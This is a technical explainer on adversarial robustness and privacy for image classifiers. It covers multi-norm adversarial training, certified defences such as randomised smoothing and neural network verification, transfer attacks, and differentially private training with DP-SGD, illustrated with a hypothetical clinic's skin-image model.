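Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a ResNet-18 against L∞ changes of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. The model classified 50.7% of the images correctly under L∞ attacks and 57.3% under L2 attacks, but only 16.0% under L1 attacks. The L2 result is better than the geometry suggests, probably because many of the most damaging L2 changes are spread thinly over the image, much like those in training. An L1 attacker can concentrate changes on a few pixels, and the training included no changes like that.

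### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Protecting a model against one change sometimes makes it weaker against another. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why with an artificial task. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong input that usually equals the label, and many weak inputs that are almost pure noise but correlate slightly with the label.

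Suppose the strong input is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak inputs, each averaging 0.03 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). The sum of the weak inputs then averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker who moves every input by 0.06 hardly changes the strong input but shifts the sum's average from 300 to −300, which makes its sign almost always wrong. An L1 attacker with a total allowance of 2 can turn the strong input from +1 to −1, but the same allowance shifts the sum by only 2.

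A model should therefore rely on the strong input to resist the L∞ attacker and on the weak inputs to resist the L1 attacker. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no classifier for this task does better than guessing on average across the two attacks. They proved nearly the same result for L∞ changes and rotations, because a rotation can move the strong input to a place where the model can't distinguish it from the weak ones.

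Real images are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that such proofs don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But their CIFAR-10 experiments do show a conflict. A model trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could also choose to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A model trained on rotations and shifts resisted them on about 83% of images but had 0.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack.

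### Training on several norms

The obvious response is to train on every kind of change that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to do this. The "max" method runs all the attacks on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all the results.

Both methods help, but a model trained against several attacks remains weaker than models trained against one. With L∞ and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the specialised models reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, each against its own attack. If robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the other, a single model could have reached 66.2% against the worse of the two, but the "max" model reached 61.1%. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

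Training against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together largely failed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many researchers considered easy. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network learned to ignore any value below the L∞ limit of 0.3. L1 and L2 attacks are allowed to push a pixel past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. The model therefore appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks during training, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

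Multi steepest descent (MSD), a method from Maini and colleagues, tries one move in each norm at every step of the attack and keeps the one with the highest loss. A single attack can therefore switch norms between steps, whereas "max" and "avg" run a separate attack for each norm. The table gives the group's CIFAR-10 results with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. An image counts in the last column only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

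| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD tripled the L∞ model's accuracy against all three norms, while losing less than three points of accuracy against L∞ attacks and about two points of clean accuracy. That trade-off is worthwhile for an owner who expects all three types of attack. The L1 row shows an implementation risk, because that model resisted the L1 version of PGD reasonably well but still failed against L1 attacks that don't follow gradients.

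An attacker can also mix types of change. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller L∞ change, so that together they used the allowance for one full-size change. This lowered the accuracy of their "max" model from 65.7% to 56.0%, although that model had trained on both types. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Twenty-one attacks and a bandit

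Running every attack on every image becomes impractical when the list is long. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 21 attacks, one in each of the three norms and 18 others, including fog, blur, JPEG artefacts and changes of colour. Starting from an L∞-trained model, they first trained on one attack at a time, for three epochs each. Training on a norm attack improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the 18 others reduced robustness to the norm attacks. Across all pairs of attacks, the total loss in robustness was larger than the total gain.

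Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs only one attack per training step. It treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. CAS scores an attack higher if the model's loss on it has been falling quickly and if the losses on other attacks also fell after its recent use. It also adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't neglect them.

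After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy, which gives half its weight to the three norms, had risen from 33.51% to 51.79%, and clean accuracy from 82.90% to 85.26%. But choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities reached 51.41% in the same time, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The best alternative on this measure, which computes the gradients for all 21 attacks at every step, reached 52.07% but took twenty times as long. Using one attack per step is therefore nearly as good as using all of them, but there is little evidence that the bandit itself adds much.

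### Other values of r

Even within one norm, a model fits the r it was trained for. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several values of r and tested each model at every value with 20-step PGD. The last two rows of the table show their own method.

| Training | r = 0 | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
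| Ordinary | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| r = 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| r = 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| r = 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| TCN, given the true r | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | 87.44% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

The Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes r as a second input. An added module, which increases the network's weights by 4.6%, uses r to rescale the signals inside the network. Training draws a different r each time, so the network in effect acts as a different model for each r.

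Attackers don't reveal r, so the model's owner has to guess it, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy. With r set to 0, the TCN had only 11.68% accuracy under an attack of 8/255. An owner can avoid this by always setting r to 8/255, and the last row shows that the TCN then still beats a model trained at 8/255 alone, by more than three points on clean images. The method did badly on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark, where a WideResNet-28-10 version reached 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for ordinary adversarial training. It also covers only L∞ changes, so it doesn't help with the L1 problem or with rotations.

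Protection fades gradually above the training r. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at r = 2/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 31.49% at 2/255, 20.56% at 3/255, 13.21% at 4/255 and 8.15% at 5/255.

### Colours, masks and weather

Some changes that leave a picture recognisable are very large in any of these norms. Turning a pure red pixel pure green, for example, moves two of its three colour values across their whole range. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifting hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, reduced the accuracy of image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

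To test how far training on a visible trick carries over, they also trained ResNet-50 models further on ImageNet, with half of the images covered by a semi-transparent geometric pattern. The models then coped with patterns of a new structure but not with patterns in new colours. Six people who classified images under one of these patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity tested. The clinic should expect the same problem with new colours if it trains its classifier on photographs with blue felt-pen marks and a patient uses red.

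Fog, blur and noise differ from all of these because nobody chooses them to fool the model. Adversarial training in L∞ or L2 generally helps with noise and blur, which mostly damage fine detail, because a model trained against small changes relies less on that detail. It can reduce accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. If fog blends a picture half and half with white, a black pixel's value rises by 127/255, far beyond r, and a difference of 16/255 between two areas shrinks to 8/255. Training at r = 8/255 discourages the model from relying on differences that small, which probably explains much of the harm.

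The usual remedy for natural corruption is data augmentation, which adds randomly corrupted copies of the images to the training data. It takes little compute because it doesn't require generating attacks, and it suits corruption from weather, which is also random. But it lowers the average loss over the sampled corruptions, while an attacker looks for the corruption with the highest loss. A model that fails on one fog pattern in a hundred is 99% accurate in random fog, but its accuracy may drop to zero when an attacker can choose the pattern.

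Random pixel noise changes the loss far less than worst-case noise of the same size. In the earlier example with 3,072 values and slopes of 0.01, an attacker who moved every value by 8/255 in the worst direction raised the loss by about 0.96. If each value moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.017, 55 times less. Training on random noise therefore does little to prepare the model for an attacker's noise.

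The protection from augmentation is also specific to the corruptions it uses. Tramèr and Boneh mention two studies of random corruptions in which no classifier did best on every corruption. The attacks in CAS don't show how well adversarial training works in real weather, because their fog and snow are patterns optimised to fool the model.

A larger pretrained model may be a better starting point. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on masks, inserted objects, changes of artistic style and common corruptions. The share of successful attacks fell by 13.4 points on average for a tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data. These effects overlap because the larger models tended to be trained on more data. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on carefully selected images, had the lowest share, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times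 as much data came close to that result but did not match it. None of these tests used gradients, so the results are not evidence of robustness to PGD.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In Hou and Liu's experiment, training at 8/255 lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 95.09% to 84.07%. Researchers disagree about whether such a drop is unavoidable.

The artificial task shows how robustness could lower accuracy. A classifier that uses the weak inputs is right 99.9% of the time, while one that resists L∞ changes can reach only 95%. More data wouldn't help, because the strong input is wrong in one case out of twenty. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the same applies to real images, because many of the patterns that help most with accuracy can be overturned by a small change, so robust models have to learn different ones.

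*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy? (2018)* gave early evidence of a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Among the 18 ImageNet models it compared, the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. On the paper's fitted curve for L∞, the change needed to fool a model is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The models also differed in design, so this correlation can't show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

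The main reply, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. In the usual benchmarks, images from different classes lie more than 2r apart. A classifier could therefore give every point the label of the nearest benchmark image. Changing an image by r would leave it within r of the original and more than r from any image of another class, so its label would stay correct. Since an accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, the trade-off must come from how researchers train their models. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee perfect results on all possible images, because some images from different classes may be closer together but too rare to appear in the test sets.

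This argument is weak because its imaginary classifier already has the labels of the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that a perfectly robust classifier can exist even when learning it is infeasible. In its construction, one input variable always gives the right label, so a simple linear model reaches 100% accuracy, but an attacker can flip that variable. The other variables are hard to flip and together also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary lookup table. With 100 such variables of two values each, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, too many to learn from any realistic amount of data.

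The CIFAR-10 results support the view that the loss of clean accuracy comes from data and training. More data and larger networks cut that loss from more than seven points to about one, so most of it was avoidable. Some loss probably remains at r = 8/255, because no classifier can satisfy both labels when an attack has made an image look like another class. The dispute matters less for the clinic, which has no trustworthy way to generate more photographs and should plan for a loss of several points either way.

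### Uneven robustness between classes

An average can also hide differences between classes. According to the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022), Benz and co-workers found that adversarially trained models differ in both accuracy and robustness from class to class, and Xu and co-workers found that adversarial training tends to introduce severe differences of this kind between groups of data. A likely reason is that similar classes lie closest together, so a model that must keep its answer stable over a wider area around each image has to misclassify some images of one class to protect the other.

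Suppose 90% of the clinic's pictures show harmless skin and 10% show something suspicious. A robust accuracy of 75% could mean 80% on the harmless pictures and 30% on the suspicious ones. Under attack, the repaired model would then misclassify 70% of the pictures from the patients who need it most. The owner should therefore measure clean and robust accuracy for each class before and after the repair. Benz and co-workers found that the natural correction, giving the weak class more weight in the loss, lowered overall performance.

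### Robust models as a source of attacks

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models make better substitutes. They used four small ImageNet networks as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 2,000 images. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

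| Substitute | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against attacks made using ordinary substitute models, but the adversarially trained targets did worse than undefended ones against attacks made using other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues offer an explanation based on which pixels influenced the models' answers. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They suggest that an attack on the adversarially trained model has to disturb the ostrich's shape, which other models use too.

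The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously, because the models were trained at r = 2/255 but attacked at 16/255, eight times as large. Changes of that size to an animal's shape may sometimes mislead people too. There are also exceptions among closely related networks. For example, attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, while those made with the adversarially trained version reduced it only to 11.95%.

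Still, Awad and colleagues have released their models, so anyone can download a robust network and use it as a substitute. Testing with only ordinary substitutes would make an adversarially trained model look much safer than it is, so the tester should include at least one adversarially trained substitute.

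## Defences that come with a proof

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate that no change of size up to r would alter the answer. It is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy under such changes, whereas accuracy measured with attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack is an upper bound. To get a certificate, researchers either run the model on many noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class, or calculate how far the network's output can move when the input changes by up to r.

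### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often for noisy copies of an image x:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise z is a separate random draw for every pixel value, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure for one image:

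1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound p on the true probability of that class. The bound may be too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the certified L2 radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

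where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the defender knows only that f classifies 90% of the original cloud correctly. The correct class loses votes fastest when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift, 0.64 away from x. After a shift of 0.3, the centre of the cloud is 0.34 from that boundary, and the correct class still gets 75% of the votes. After a shift of 0.64, the centre is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

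The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its L2 length is about 28, but it is spread over 3,072 directions, so its typical size in the direction of the attack is only 0.5. An ordinary network is not trained on images this noisy, so the owner has to train f on copies of the training images with the same level of noise.

Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the picture, so f makes more mistakes and p falls. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

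One certified prediction therefore takes 100,100 model calls. On a single graphics card, that was 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer calls. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the model abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by pushing images towards a tie, even within the certified radius.

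### PixelDP and the link to privacy

Lecuyer and co-workers had already proposed smoothing under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. "DP" stands for differential privacy, whose guarantee applies to single records in a dataset. PixelDP treats the image as the dataset and its pixel values as the records. With enough noise, a small change to the image changes the probability of each class by at most a factor of e^ε (ignoring δ).

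The probability of the top class, p₁, can then fall to p₁/e^ε, and that of the runner-up, p₂, can rise to p₂ × e^ε. The answer is safe if p₁ is more than e^(2ε) times p₂. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9, so ε can be as high as 1.10. The bound then puts both classes at 30%, which is impossible if there are only two, because their probabilities must sum to 100%. The real safe range is therefore larger than PixelDP can prove. Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy inequalities and got a much larger radius from the same votes.

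PixelDP uses the mathematics of differential privacy, but it doesn't protect the privacy of training data. Its guarantee compares one trained model's outputs on two versions of an input. A guarantee for a patient's record would have to compare two models, one trained with the record and one without it. Adding noise when the model is used doesn't protect the record, because the record has already influenced the weights. Training on noisy copies doesn't protect it either, because nothing limits how far hundreds of copies of one photograph, all with the same label, can move the weights. Differential privacy for training data requires that limit, plus noise in the training updates. Smoothing could therefore help with the clinic's first failure but not its second.

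### Bounds carried through the layers

Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with a range from x − r to x + r for every input value and computes the range of every number in the next layer. The low end of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. For the earlier three-input model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), r = 0.1 gives a score between 0.65 and 1.35. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each range. If the low end of the right class's score in the last layer is above the high end of every other class's score, the prediction has a certificate.

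The ranges become too wide as the network gets deeper, because they don't record which numbers rise and fall together. Suppose each layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, u and v. Two such layers give 2u and 2v. If u and v can each vary by up to 0.1 either way, the true outputs vary by up to 0.2 either way, but the computed ranges widen to 0.2 either way after the first layer and 0.4 after the second. After ten layers they are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

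One answer is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this lowers its accuracy. Another is to use a better verifier, such as the CROWN family of methods, which bounds each number by a linear function of the input and so preserves cancellations like the one above. Some error remains at every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. A branch-and-bound search removes this error by treating the two cases separately, but each split can double the number of cases, so thirty splits can produce about a billion.

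The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques and won the 2026 edition of an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the 13 tools that took part. The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the tasks for this network let the attacker change only one pixel. A benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of network, used two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 weights each.

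Seven-layer networks that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify are a better guide to what is feasible. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an L∞ limit of 2/255, it certified correct answers on 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. A wider version had higher clean accuracy, 85.37% against 83.54%, but the verifier certified only 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. Even a modest increase in width can therefore lower certified accuracy by more than it raises clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network and describes the choice as in line with recent work.

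Verifiers can also contain bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One of its benchmarks contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Rounding is also a problem. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other found a counterexample to it.

### A limit built into the network

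A network's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the top class leads by 0.3 and that lead has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no L2 change smaller than 0.3 can overturn it. The certificate takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if no change is doubled by all ten.

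*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so every layer has a constant of 1. Its design also takes little enough computation to train that it scales to 2 billion weights, compared with the usual tens or hundreds of millions.

One argument against using smoothing in security-critical settings is that up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false. That seems too strict, because when all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number cuts the permitted error rate to one in a million at the same radius. The number of model calls smoothing needs is a more serious objection.

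### Certified accuracy today

The table shows results for three methods. Within an L2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, an attacker can change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

| Dataset | Method | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Formal verification (Ladner and colleagues) | L∞ 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Formal verification (Ladner and colleagues) | L∞ 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
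| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | L2 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | L2 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
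| ImageNet | Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | L2 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Models with a robustness proof are much less accurate than the best models without one. At L∞ 8/255, the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the certified model here has 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The certified figure may not be the highest achieved, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the leaders at this setting.

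On ImageNet, the Lipschitz network with 2 billion weights is still 15 points behind the 2019 smoothing result at radius 1.0. Smoothing has since improved, and newer versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to f. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these versions beat its own method on ImageNet, though its method is 9 to 12 times faster.

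Some recent claims need checking against the formula. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. It also reports certificates at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, which is a radius of 8σ. Plain smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image to certify that radius, so these certificates, if valid, must rest on some other argument.

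### Does a certificate make a model secure?

The main point of *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular class 75% of the time. Smoothing would certify every picture (at a radius of 0.34 if σ = 0.5), even though the classifier would be useless. An adversarial example can get a certificate too, so the owner can't tell from a certificate whether somebody has altered the picture.

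This objection has a good answer if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an incoming picture has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5. The original then lies inside the certified region and would have received the same answer, so an attack can't have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, but only if the model was already wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction holds against an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is about whether attackers stay within one, and the phishing attackers who cropped and blurred their pages did not.

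An L2 certificate covers only a much smaller L∞ change, because its radius must be divided by the square root of the number of values in the input. For ImageNet, that square root is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 0.33/255 to every value, which is less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Researchers can certify other kinds of change, but the certified changes are often tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 contest covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

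Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where no adversarial example exists, so they can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates anyway, so secrecy hampers only attackers without them. It is still good advice for the clinic, because anyone who knows σ can work out p from the radius. Publishing the radius would therefore reveal the confidence score that the clinic had hidden to hamper membership inference.

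The methods' computing requirements are difficult to compare. Smoothing needs many model calls, but they can run in parallel and take little memory. Bound propagation may need only one pass but uses a lot of memory. The verification contest tests its tools on hardware of equal cost but doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz networks. If the clinic received 1,000 uploads a day and each took 110 seconds to certify, it would need more than one graphics card running around the clock.

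Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that any gain in robustness is still a gain by arguing that the word "guarantee" may lead owners to neglect other protections. They support this with a comparison to privacy guarantees that can turn into advertising, but cite no cases of owners who neglected other protections. The danger lies mostly in how people describe certificates, and owners can reduce it by stating the norm, the radius and the certified accuracy together. For the 2019 ImageNet model at radius 1.0, this would mean disclosing that 63% of the test images had no certified correct answer.

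## Differential privacy: how to train with it

Adversarial training and certificates address the clinic's first failure, on altered photographs, but not the second, in which a tester guessed with 68% accuracy whether a photograph had been in the training data. The standard remedy for the second is to retrain the model with differential privacy.

### Why models memorise records

Training lowers the loss on each record. When many records share a pattern, such as the ragged outline of a dangerous mole, learning that pattern can lower the loss on all of them. A photograph with a wrong label or an unusual tattoo fits no shared pattern, so its loss falls only if the weights adapt to that one picture. Every pass through the data repeats this adjustment, and a large network has enough weights to store many such exceptions. The model ends up with a lower loss on its training records than on similar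 new ones, and the simple loss attack exploits this difference.

A model's weights sometimes retain enough detail to recover a training record. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites work that found a "fingerprint" of each training image in a classifier's weights, which an attacker could use to reconstruct the image. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text, sometimes without an attack.

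### The definition

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(X)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible trained models. The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. X and X′ can also swap places, so the record can neither raise nor lower any probability by much.

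Suppose training without a certain patient's photograph has a 10% chance of producing a model that flags her mole. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the photograph keeps that chance between 3.7% and 27%. At ε = 0, no record could change the chance of any outcome, so the model couldn't learn from the data at all.

The δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. With 50,000 records and δ = 1/50,000, it would publish one patient's record on average, so researchers try to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

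*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) lists two properties that make the definition practical. First, nothing an attacker does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, unless the attacker gets access to the data some other way. Second, the budgets of successive training runs add up. If the clinic retrained on the same patients every month at ε = 1, its guarantee after a year would be ε = 12.

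### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD is ordinary training with a limit on each record's gradient and noise in every update. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than C to length C and leave the shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the gradients.
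5. Add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
7. Update the running total of ε, and stop training before it exceeds the budget.

The third step is called clipping, and σ is the noise multiplier.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a batch has two records, and the clipping threshold C is 1. The first record's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The second record's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). Without clipping, the sum would have been (3.3, 4.4), nearly all of it from the first record.

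With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each number, about as large as the sum, so the update is close to random. If the batch instead has 4,096 records, half of each kind, the average gradient is still (0.45, 0.6), but dividing by 4,096 shrinks the noise's standard deviation to about 0.00024. The model can therefore learn from the batch as a whole, although no single record can change the sum by more than C.

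A real gradient has one number for each weight, and each number gets noise. With a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 1,000, or 0.24 after averaging over 4,096 records, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. Larger models therefore tend to need larger batches.

Some standard network parts don't work with DP-SGD. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the signals from each image using the other images in the batch, so one record can affect every gradient in the batch and clipping no longer limits its influence. Mokhtari and colleagues use substitutes such as group normalisation, which uses only the image itself.

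### Adding up the steps

Random batches reduce the privacy loss from each step, because a given record usually isn't in the batch. According to Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, a step with a privacy loss of ε on the batch alone has a privacy loss of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) on the whole dataset, where q is the probability that a given record is in the batch. With q = 1%, a step with ε = 1 on the batch has a privacy loss of 0.017 on the whole dataset.

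Over 10,000 steps, that still adds up to about 170, which would be no protection. But simple addition uses the worst case for every step. In practice, the noise makes a record look present at one step and absent at another, so much of the evidence cancels out. A privacy accountant is a program that accounts for this cancellation and computes a much smaller total.

Abadi and co-workers introduced the moments accountant in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). With q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gave ε = 1.26 after 100 passes through the data, where the best general-purpose formula gave 9.34. After 400 passes, the values were 2.55 and 24.22. Four times as much training about doubled the moments accountant's ε, so ε grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

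Newer accountants are close to exact. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that a tighter accountant can make a method look better even when the training hasn't changed, so a claimed ε should come with the accountant's name. The calculation also assumes that batches are drawn at random, but ordinary training code usually shuffles the data and slices it into batches, which the formula above doesn't cover.

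### What ε means for membership inference

An attacker's rule for guessing "member" picks out a set of trained models, namely those for which the rule gives that answer. That set can serve as S in the definition. The left side is then the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of naming a record that was in the training data. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of naming it when it wasn't. The definition becomes

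$$\mathrm{TPR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the same relation in terms of statistical tests, where the FPR is the significance level and the TPR is the power.

Low false-positive rates matter most, because an attacker who rarely identifies anyone wrongly can trust the identifications they make. The table shows the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The second column uses only the stated ε. The third gives a tighter bound because it accounts for all the (ε, δ) pairs that DP-SGD satisfies. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends summarising these pairs with one number, which treats the whole training run as a single addition of Gaussian noise. The third column uses that approximation with δ = 10⁻⁵.

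| ε | Highest TPR from ε alone | Highest TPR from all pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8% |

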